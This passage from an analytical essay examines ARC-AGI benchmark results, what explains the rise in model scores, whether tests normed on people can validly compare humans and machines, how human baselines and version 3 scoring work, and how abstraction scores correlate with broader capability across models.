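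Patel, in *Francois Chollet*, made a more empirical case to Chollet in June 2024. He thought language models were on the same spectrum of ability as people, some of whom also do badly on puzzles like Raven's matrices. The models of the time had fewer than a trillion parameters, while the human brain has perhaps 10 to 30 trillion synapses, so by this crude count the models were at least ten times smaller than the brain. Larger models also seemed to learn more general skills. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers by using a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt.

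Patel also expected ARC to follow the pattern of earlier benchmarks, on which models had improved slowly and then suddenly. A model can improve a lot before its score rises noticeably. If its chance of solving a typical puzzle rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, its expected score on 100 puzzles only rises from 0.1 to 1. Another tenfold improvement raises the score to 10, and one more brings it close to 100. Models might therefore have been improving steadily in the early 2020s, even though their scores were low.

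Patel said that his most optimistic friends expected to add reinforcement learning that rewarded chains of reasoning with correct answers, and he did not claim that larger models would be enough by themselves. His friends considered this addition relatively straightforward and expected it within a couple of years. He also admitted that ARC was a problem for their view. At a recent dinner, he had shown a puzzle to experienced researchers who were sure that a language model could solve it. ChatGPT failed when they gave it a screenshot.

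### What Chollet predicted

Chollet told Patel he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning would keep producing gains but would not lead to AGI. He described a language model as a large curve fitted to its training data. In his view, a larger model stores more small programs and can do more tasks, but can only handle situations close to ones it has seen.

His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed with a shift of nine, although the general rule is the same. He argued that scaling up specific skills does not produce generality.

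He considered reasoning about an unfamiliar problem "the very hard and unobvious part". He expected it to require a different kind of system, one that relied mainly on an explicit search through possible programs and used neural networks to guide the search. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year. Knoop, who joined the interview, expected ARC to take years to solve.

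Chollet also conceded that language models could generalise to some extent, and he called several disputed points empirical questions. He said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were truly new to it. This is hard to check, because outsiders can't see what a company has trained its models on. His forecast about the 80% score is easier to judge.

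### Did larger base models improve?

For years, version 1 scores fit Chollet's view of base models. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) quotes Knoop's list of these scores. GPT-2 scored 0% in 2019, and so did GPT-3 in 2020, although it had more than 100 times as many parameters. GPT-4 reached 2% in 2023, and GPT-4o 5% in 2024.

Base models' scores did not grow as fast in 2025 as the last two figures might suggest to a supporter of scaling. According to ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, xAI's Grok 3 scored only 5.5% that year and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 4.4%, and both scored 0% on version 2. If the score had kept multiplying by 2.5 every year, base models would have reached about 31% in 2026.

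Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an important exception in this record. It had no reasoning training, yet it scored 14% on the semi-private puzzles in 2024, nearly three times GPT-4o's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compared it with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which scored 18%. On the public puzzles the two models tied at about 21%, and o1-preview took more than ten times as long. These results made it reasonable, in September 2024, to doubt that reasoning training added much.

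Later comparisons favour reasoning training more clearly. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 16.5% on version 1 at its low-effort setting, three times Grok 3's score, at a similar cost per puzzle (0.99 cents against 0.93 cents).

Size still helped among reasoning models. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 scored 41% at low effort and the smaller o4-mini scored 21%. But o4-mini reached about 42% at medium effort, so longer reasoning could make up for a model's smaller size.

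These results are weaker evidence about pure text prediction than the term "base model" suggests. ARC Prize's leaderboard uses "base LLM" for any general-purpose model that answers in one go without extended reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also been trained as chat assistants.

The evidence from 2026 is thin. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest base models still performed poorly on version 1 in March, but "poorly" could mean 6% or 25%. In the PotARCin experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 kept more than half its score without a thinking budget, so some of the ability seems not to need long reasoning. But Opus 4.6 is a reasoning model and had probably seen those puzzles.

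### o3-preview and the o3 that OpenAI released

On 5 December 2024, Chollet and colleagues described the benchmark as still unbeaten after five years. ARC Prize announced o3-preview's results 15 days later.

OpenAI had asked for tests at two levels of computing. At the lower level, the model made 6 attempts at each puzzle, and at the higher level it made 1,024. These are the figures that ARC Prize gives for the 100 semi-private puzzles:

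| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Each attempt used roughly 56,000 tokens at both levels of computing, so the extra computing went into making more attempts. Using 170 times as many tokens cut the share of failed puzzles by about half.

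The token counts are more reliable than the prices. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from another model's price, and it has revised its estimates more than once. The current figures use o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The first section's figure of $200 a puzzle appears to come from pricing the same tokens at o1-pro's much higher rate. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

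ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3-preview that wasn't trained on public puzzles, so it could not say how much that training had helped.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 came closer to such a test. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI had not directly trained this model on ARC-AGI, though the model had probably seen some of the puzzles online. It scored 53% on version 1 at medium effort, which was 23 points below o3-preview's lower score but 48 points above GPT-4o. It therefore kept about two-thirds of o3-preview's lead over GPT-4o.

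The missing 23 points can't be attributed to the training puzzles alone. The released o3 was a different model that OpenAI had tuned for chat and products, and users could not give it as much computing power as o3-preview had used. ARC Prize also counted 7 puzzles as failures because the model returned no answer. At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but those 37 were probably among the easier ones.

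### Was reasoning training a new idea?

If o3-preview counts as a language model, Chollet's forecast failed within six months. He did not accept that description, writing in the December announcement that the result "proves that architecture is everything" and that nobody could have achieved it by giving GPT-4 more computing power. In his view, o3, unlike earlier models, could combine what it knew into a new program for each puzzle.

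Chollet suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, with another model judging which were promising. This would resemble the guided program search he had recommended, but he pointed out two differences. The programs were sentences instead of code, so the system could not run them to see whether they worked. It also relied on examples of reasoning that human experts had labelled. He acknowledged that his account was speculative, since OpenAI had not published how o3 worked.

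Supporters of scaling can reply that o3 is still a large neural network trained on data, and that companies scale reasoning training much as they scale text prediction, by giving the model more problems, letting it make more attempts and spending more on computing. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising steadily each time the computing was multiplied by a fixed amount.

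But until then, "scaling" had mostly meant training larger models on more text. If the word covers any method that improves with more computing power, it also covers the program search that Chollet preferred.

ARC Prize changed its mind about how new the method was. In September 2024, it wrote that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, but still worked by fitting a curve to data. It expected such models to do poorly on problems that needed new reasoning. Three months later, it wrote that the o series had overcome language models' inability to recombine their knowledge. o3's higher scores may have justified the revision, but they don't show that it worked in a fundamentally different way from o1.

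Chollet was right that enlarging base models would not solve ARC, at least at the sizes companies had tried. Patel's friends were right that reinforcement learning on top of a language model would soon help, and it did so sooner than they had predicted. They also called it straightforward, which is harder to judge because OpenAI worked on it privately before releasing o1. As far as outsiders can tell, the breakthrough did not require the explicit program search that Chollet had expected to contribute most.

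### Three explanations and what they predict

The main possible explanations for the rise in scores are larger base models, more reasoning training, and training data aimed at the benchmark, and each explanation leads to different expectations.

| | Larger base models | More reasoning training | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Scores rise steadily with size | Scores stay low without reasoning training | Scores rise once similar puzzles are in the training data |
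| Cost | A single quick answer is enough | Longer reasoning helps, and better-trained models need less of it | Familiar kinds of puzzle become cheap, unfamiliar ones do not |
| A new benchmark's first day | The largest models do well | Reasoning models do well without having prepared | All models do badly until developers have had time to prepare |

Base models' results suggest that abstraction ability depends on reasoning training, and that neither size alone nor having seen the puzzles is enough. Chollet told Patel that language models had trained on the public puzzles, yet GPT-4o still scored 5%.

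Training on many puzzles may do little for a model that can't adapt during the test. The researcher Jack Cole reached about 35% with a small language model trained on millions of generated puzzles. Chollet says it would have scored only 1% or 2% without further training on each test puzzle. His estimate may be too low for such models in general, since a similar system from Akyürek and colleagues scored 18.3% on public puzzles without test-time training.

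Scores rise with longer reasoning, and ARC Prize notes that the gains usually level off. But ARC Prize pointed out in its post on o1 that brute-force search produces a similar curve, as Greenblatt's sampling of programs with GPT-4o did. So a rising curve shows that extra attempts help, but not that the model reasons well.

The fall in cost between generations tells us more. In o3-preview's results, each tenfold increase in tokens added about 5.3 points:

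```
(87.5 − 75.7) ÷ log10(170) ≈ 5.3 points per tenfold increase
```

If that rate had continued, a score of 94.5% would have required 21 times as many tokens as the higher level, or about $96,000 a puzzle. By March 2026, Vahdati and colleagues had reported a system combining several models that reached 94.5% for $11.40, and 72.9% on version 2 for $38.90. The projection is rough because it rests on two points, and token prices had changed, but more attempts by the same model could not have produced this result. The models must have become much better at the puzzles, through better reasoning, more practice or both.

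Results on new benchmarks fit the targeted-data explanation best. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, both scored 0%, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. The released version of o3 scored 2.9% a month later. But reasoning models were the first to score above 0%. Claude Opus 4 reached 8.6%, while Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick remained at 0%.

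Version 3 followed a similar pattern. No leading model scored above 1% at launch, and ARC Prize reported that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not either. In July, Opus 5 reached 30%, after Anthropic's Fable models had scored about 20%. We would expect roughly this pattern if developers needed a few months to study the public games and prepare training data.

But a low score on the first day is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that current models do badly. Small errors can also add up. Suppose a rule has five steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will get the whole rule right only about 3% of the time:

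```
0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.03
0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90
```

If more reasoning training raises the model's accuracy on each step to 98%, its score rises from 3% to 90%. A general improvement can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on a test with compound rules. Even without targeted practice, this would help explain why scores on versions 2 and 3 stayed near zero at first and then rose faster than scores on version 1. Version 3's scoring formula exaggerates the effect.

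Opus 5's play also suggests that some of the gain was general. The Decoder reports that the model translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. A model could have learned this from mathematics, without practicing on similar games. However, a few replays can't show where most of the improvement came from.

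Reasoning training and targeted data may not be separate causes, because a company that runs the practice loop described earlier is doing both. Whether high scores indicate general intelligence depends on how much of the training reward came from puzzles like those in the test, which companies have not disclosed.

Reasoning training explains the breakthrough of 2024 and 2025 better than either alternative, although it was applied to large base models. Targeted data could have contributed much more to the near-perfect scores of 2026. Each point of the released o3's 53% on version 1 may therefore be better evidence of general ability than each of the last few points that took the leading models to 98.5%.

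## Can tests normed on people measure intelligence in machines?

Psychologists norm an intelligence test by giving it to a large sample of people and expressing later scores relative to that sample. An IQ of 130, for example, is two standard deviations above average, a level about one person in 44 reaches. ARC Prize makes a similar but looser comparison when it sets a model's score beside people's scores on the same puzzles. We learn little about a machine from either comparison unless its score means the same thing as a person's.

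### Why a short test predicts so much about a person

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who got good marks in one subject tended to get them in others, even ones as different as classics and music. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every varied set of mental tests. They can use it to calculate a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among the scores.

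Because of these correlations, a puzzle test is informative about much more than puzzles. If two tests correlate at 0.5, the best guess for someone who scores 130 on one is 115 on the other. The guess will often be wrong for an individual, but it is much better than guessing without a score, and the test may take only half an hour.

People who do well on abstract puzzles tend to do well on other mental tests, but this correlation describes how people differ from one another, not the puzzles themselves. People have similar brains and broadly similar childhoods. Hardly anyone spends years practising one kind of puzzle, whereas a company can train a model on almost nothing else. Even if scores on different tests also correlate across AI models, the reason may be different.

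### What would make the scores comparable?

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of getting any particular score, whichever group they belong to:

```
P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)
```

A maths test full of long word problems in English fails this condition for children still learning English. A girl who has just arrived from Brazil may be as good at maths as her classmate and still score lower, because the test also measures her English.

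Psychologists often check for invariance with a simple model of each part of a test:

```
expected score = intercept + loading × ability
```

The loading is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and the intercept is the expected score when ability is zero. If a group has a higher intercept on one part of the test, its members get extra points there for some reason other than the ability.

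Measurement invariance can fail even between generations. Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues compared people tested years apart and found that a rise in the underlying abilities could not fully explain the higher scores.

A test can measure different abilities in different groups of people, and this problem is probably much worse when comparing people with machines. In the digit-span task, a common part of IQ tests, the test-taker repeats a string of digits forwards or backwards. People have to hold the digits in mind, and those who can manage longer strings tend to reason better too. A language model has the digits in its context and only needs to copy them, so a high score is little evidence that it reasons well. It is difficult to check formally whether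 a test measures the same ability in people and models, because this requires many independent test-takers in each group, and many leading models are versions of one another.

### Tests for any kind of mind

In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), David Dowe and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo responded to a proposal to judge computers by IQ tests. They pointed to a program that Dowe and Pritika Sanghi had described in 2003. The program had fewer than 1,000 lines of code and no general abilities, yet it scored close to the human average on several IQ tests.

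In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo proposed deriving a task's difficulty from the task itself instead of from how many people fail it. A task would be harder if even its simplest successful strategy was long or took a lot of effort to find. In principle, such a scale could apply to people, animals and machines.

A scale of this kind does not guarantee a good test, as one of his own experiments showed. In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), he and colleagues including Javier Insa-Cabrera tested people and a simple learning algorithm in the same small abstract environments. The algorithm scored about as well as the people, even though the people were obviously far more capable in general.

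In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet proposed borrowing the methods of psychometrics, the science of mental testing, but not its existing tests. He thought ordinary IQ tests were unsuitable for machines because they are built on the assumption that the test-taker is human. He recommended measuring broad abilities with varied tasks that test-takers have not seen before, and wanted AI tests to meet psychologists' standards of reliability, validity, standardisation and freedom from bias. A test for both people and machines should not require knowledge that only people acquire, or reward irrelevant advantages such as fast reactions.

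Vahdati and colleagues write that ARC-AGI's design allows people and machines to be compared on an equal footing. The design removes some obvious sources of bias, such as vocabulary. But people see coloured shapes where models usually receive numbers, and a model may have practised on far more puzzles than any person. Researchers therefore still have to show measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same ability in both groups.

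### An IQ test for language models

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave language models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024). Most models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile of people on working memory and at or above the 98th on verbal comprehension. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns, the models that accepted images scored between the 0.1th and the 10th percentile.

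Such a profile is extremely rare in people. The 98th percentile corresponds to a score of about 131 and the 10th to about 81. If the two scores correlate at 0.6 in people, only about one person in 10,000 would have a gap of 50 points or more in that direction. A single IQ for such a model would average two largely unrelated results.

Current models handle images much better than 2024 models did, so the low scores are out of date. The study is still good evidence that verbal scores don't necessarily predict visual scores in models the way they do in people.

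Models and people resemble each other more on some tests than on others. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game in which players read evidence in stages and answer open-ended questions. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. The paper also tests for features of a case that affected models and people differently, which is close to checking for invariance. It found few, though models did worse on longer cases, and reasoning models had an advantage early on, when there was little evidence. Having so few differences makes the comparison on detective cases more credible, but it doesn't show that a model in the top 5% would match people of that rank at other things.

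### Scoring models on ten human abilities

Researchers can measure each ability separately instead of predicting many abilities from one test. Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used ten areas, worth 10 points each, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities that psychologists built largely from correlations among test scores.

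| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Abstraction puzzles belong mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, so even a perfect solver of them would gain about 10 of the 100 points that way.

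One objection is that adding the points lets strength in one area make up for a complete lack of another. GPT-5 scored 57 although it could not store long-term memories at all. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would give it zero. Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a compromise that penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 about 24%. But a severe penalty could underrate a person with profound amnesia, who may also be unable to store new memories but can still be highly intelligent.

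The equal weights are also a choice, and nothing in the theory implies that speed matters as much as reasoning. A deeper objection is that the ten areas come from studies of how people differ. Machine abilities may divide up in other ways, and a model can use one ability to hide the lack of another, for example by keeping a long record in its context instead of forming memories. The paper discusses this kind of substitution. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the total, because they show where a model is weak without assuming that its other abilities are similar.

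### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize's best-known human score is for a panel of people rather than an individual. If ten people try ten puzzles, each person solves two, and every puzzle has two solvers, then the panel has solved 100% of the puzzles but the average person has solved 20%.

The human score usually cited for version 1 is 98%, which one person achieved on the 100 private puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, a second person scored 97%, and together the two solved every puzzle. The 100% cited for version 2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) put both numbers in the same row of its launch table. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* pointed out that this makes version 2 look slightly easier for people than version 1, although its designers made it harder.

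The averages are much lower, and they differ because they cover different puzzles and count attempts differently.

| Version | Average | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | Public training puzzles, three attempts |
| 1 | 64.2% | Public evaluation puzzles, three attempts |
| 1 | 60.2% | Public evaluation puzzles, two attempts |
| 2 | 62% | Every test grid tried out, including those later dropped |
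| 2 | 66% | Test grids in the final version |
| 2 | 75% | The final version, averaged by puzzle |
| 2 | 60% | ARC Prize's launch table, which does not name the set |
| 2 | 53% or lower | The forum post's estimate for the semi-private set |

The version 1 averages come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,729 people recruited online. ARC Prize listed their 64.2% average, which allowed three attempts, beside model scores that allowed two. With two attempts, people averaged 60.2%, and even this figure favours them slightly because they learned whether their first answer was right before trying again. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles did not finish the experiment. Allowing for this, *H-ARC* estimates that the two-attempt average is between 52.4% and 65.4%.

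Vahdati and colleagues give 77% for the public evaluation puzzles. That appears to be a mix-up, since 77.2% is the upper estimate for the easier training puzzles.

Individual scores also varied widely around the average. Each person received only a few evaluation puzzles, usually five. About a third solved every puzzle they tried, and about a sixth solved none.

For version 2, Chollet and his co-authors tested 407 people in person. The human score of 75% seems to give every puzzle equal weight, whereas the score of 66% counts every attempt at a test grid. Both scores include the public training puzzles, which are easier, so neither is ideal for comparison with a model's score on the semi-private set.

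The forum post's 53% is the average number of people who solved a semi-private puzzle, about 4.8, divided by the nine or ten people who ARC Prize said had tried each one. But the study recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 each. If the semi-private grids also averaged 7.3 attempts, the figure would be about 66%.

The test conditions probably lowered these scores. The researchers counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt. They also paid $5 per solved puzzle in a 90-minute session, so it made sense to skip the hard ones.

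An average person therefore scores 60% on either version, give or take several points. Leading models passed that level on version 1 in December 2024, with o3-preview, and on version 2 by February 2026, when Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%. The forum post suggested that some version 2 puzzles had several valid answers and predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% suggests that few puzzles are so ambiguous that two guesses are not enough.

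A score near 100% can't show how far a system exceeds able people, at least on version 1. Chollet and his co-authors acknowledge that people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve over 97% of it without much effort.

They also found no clear relationship between people's version 2 results and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, and concluded that the puzzles test general problem-solving. This suggests that specialised knowledge doesn't help much. But people with more general ability also tend to be better at mathematics, so a good test of general ability might have shown some relationship with mathematical background. Giving the same people an established intelligence test would show more directly whether the puzzles measure general ability.

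### How version 3 turns moves into a score

To see how the version 3 scoring formula from the first section works over a whole game, suppose a system finishes three of five levels, matching the human baseline on the first and taking twice as many actions on the next two:

| Level | Weight | Human ÷ system | Squared | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 1 | 1 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.3% |
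| 3 | 3/15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | unfinished | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | unfinished | 0 | 0% |
| Game | | | | 15% |

The system finished 60% of the levels but scores 15%. If it had matched the baseline on all three, it would have scored 40%.

When version 3 of ARC-AGI launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best person on each level, and scores were capped at 100% per level. Both rules changed on 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline is now the median person among those who finished the level, and the cap is 115%.

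ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the benchmark's scoring. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the old baseline out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level.

The new baseline is the same as the old one on levels that only two or three people complete. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the upper of the two middle results, so with either two or three finishers the baseline is still the second-best person's result.

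The April edition of *ARC-AGI-3* gives two different caps on the score for each level. Its text sets the maximum at 115%, but its printed formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's online documentation agrees with the text. Ignoring the level weights, a player who uses 20% fewer actions than the baseline on half the levels and 25% more on the other half would score about 90% by the text and 98% by the formula. The same player would have scored 82% under the March rules.

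ARC Prize estimated that the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point. These rules may help explain why Claude Opus 4.6's score doubled between the March and April editions. But GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rules are never stricter than the old ones, so something else must also have changed, perhaps which runs ARC Prize counted.

With the higher cap, extra credit on some levels can also now make up for slower play on others. A system can therefore score 100% without matching the median on every level, although ARC Prize says that a perfect score means it has matched or beaten the median on all of them.

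### Are people and models on the same scale?

At launch, ARC Prize contrasted people, who could solve 100% of the games, with models that scored below 1%. The Decoder warned that these numbers were not on the same scale. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, while the model figure measures efficiency.

Individual people finish far fewer than 100% of the games. ARC Prize has published 342 human attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 (42%) reached the end. All 10 people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The private games are harder, so their average completion rate is probably lower.

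The selection rule lets in some games that most people can't finish. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers would finish it. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games, so a few of the games it kept may be harder for people than its results suggest.

momom2 called the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. The post objected that the scoring punishes any performance below the baseline, conceals any above it, and comes without an analysis of how the average person scores. Other critics complained that the original baseline was the second-best of ten people who had signed up to solve puzzles, not an average member of the public.

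Chollet replied that the testers were regular people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, and that in most games at least five out of ten finished. He said the second-best result was well short of optimal play and very achievable. He pointed out that the limit applied only to moves in the game, so a model could do unlimited computing between them. He answered the related complaint about bare prompts by saying that an AGI should need no special help with games that ordinary people learn without instructions.

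His reply deals well with the suspicion that ARC Prize had used an elite group, but not with the mismatch between the two headline numbers. However, that mismatch did not create the gap between people and models in the spring. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the same formula used for models, while the best model scored about 0.5% on the harder hidden games.

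Unlimited thinking time between moves is a problem for measurement invariance. Developers can let a model run before each move for as long as they are willing to pay. The human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, and ARC Prize paid them a bonus for finishing games, not for using few moves. A person in a hurry may press a key to see what it does instead of working it out first. Two equally able players could therefore get different scores because one had more time and a better reason to save moves. ARC Prize could measure this effect by giving a new group of people unlimited time and paying them for every move they saved.

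## Do abstraction scores track wider capability across models?

AI models that score high on one test tend to score high on others, as people do, so a general-purpose model that does well on ARC-AGI will usually do well elsewhere. But much of this correlation exists because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. When two models were released within a few months of each other, their ARC-AGI scores are a much weaker guide to which is better at other work.

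### How closely do benchmark scores agree?

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Researchers often summarise such correlations with factor analysis or with principal component analysis, a closely related method. Both look for a weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. If every pair of k benchmarks correlates at r, the first component's share of the total variance is:

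```
share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k
```

The first component would explain 8% of the variance in scores if the 12 benchmarks were uncorrelated, and 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79. A large first component therefore mostly reflects the average correlation between benchmarks, and doesn't show that a single ability causes the scores.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an early large analysis of 591 models and concluded that the scores reflected achievement more than intelligence. The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a few components could describe language models well enough to predict their performance on other tasks. Newer work includes Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

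| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. The figures for models are higher, but the share depends heavily on which test-takers and tests a researcher includes, so the difference doesn't mean that models have more general intelligence than people. Krakauer's 19 models run from Llama 2 70B Chat to o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, a range of ability that would be enormous in a human sample.

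Researchers also disagree about how many further factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with an earlier study that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It suggests that collections of AI tests are not yet varied enough to settle the question, whereas psychologists spent decades assembling theirs.

Reasoning models may have weakened the correlations. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. But the later group contained only four models. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

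### Where does ARC-AGI fit in?

These factor analyses provide little evidence about ARC-AGI itself. Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents, following instructions and professional work, but not abstract puzzles. Krakauer's data includes a benchmark called ARC, but this appears to be the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a 2018 set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks created since 2023, which excludes ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 is not among the benchmarks with the largest weights.

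Version 1 does appear in a different kind of analysis. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores:

```
expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))
```

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the faster scores rise as models improve.

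A single number for each model explained benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average. The exceptions gave some indication of companies' priorities. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, where a model guesses the country shown in a picture. The researchers did not list ARC-AGI among the exceptions.

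Epoch AI uses the same method, with a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index now covers 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Comparing a model's ARC-AGI score with its index value is therefore partly circular, because the score helps determine the index value.

Epoch AI's index includes ARC-AGI scores, so comparing those scores with the index is partly circular. The effect is small for a model with dozens of scores, but Epoch AI requires only four, so two ARC-AGI results could make up half the evidence. Across the benchmarks it compared, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its own components, against 0.73 between separate benchmarks. Some of that difference comes from the circularity, and some arises because an average of many tests is less noisy than one test.

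### Eight models compared

The table lists eight models' ARC-AGI scores from earlier sections beside their capability estimates from Ho and colleagues. The highest estimate in that paper was 2.65, for GPT-5.

| Model | Released | Estimated capability | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 1.60 | 2% | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 5% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 14% | |
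| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 2.09 | | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.26 | | 8.6% |
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | 2.29 | | 0% |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 2.47 | 42% | |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2.51 | 53% | 2.9% |

The five models rank in the same order by version 1 score as by capability, so the rank correlation is 1. If the two orders were unrelated, this would happen once in 120 times. The comparison is slightly circular, since version 1 was one of the 38 benchmarks and the average model had only about seven scores.

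Version 2 was not among the 38, so that comparison is free of circularity. It also covers a much narrower band of dates, because all four models came out between January and May 2025:

```
                 rank by capability    rank by version 2 score
GPT-4.5                  1                      1.5
Claude Opus 4            2                      4
o3-mini                  3                      1.5
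o3                       4                      3

rank correlation = 0.21
```

Four models are far too few for a reliable estimate. Without Claude Opus 4, the correlation would be 0.87. Reasoning effort also differs between the two columns, since o3's ARC-AGI scores come from medium effort and its capability estimate from high effort. Still, we would expect the correlation to fall, as it did from 1 to 0.21, when the models are close in age and two of them score zero.

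Version 1 shows the same weakness among models of similar age. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about a month apart and have nearly equal capability estimates, but Claude solved almost three times as many puzzles.

The formula can also predict a score from capability. A curve through GPT-4o and o3 has a slope of about 4.1 and a difficulty of 2.48. It predicts 2.5% for GPT-4 (actual score 2%), 6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (14%) and 49% for o4-mini (42%). So general capability roughly predicted whether a model would solve almost none of version 1 or about half of it, but not its score to within a few points.

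### Newer models are better at everything

Suppose release date explains half the variation in models' scores on each of two benchmarks, and the scores have nothing else in common. They will still correlate at 0.5 because both have improved over the same years, so the correlation alone would not show that one skill supports the other.

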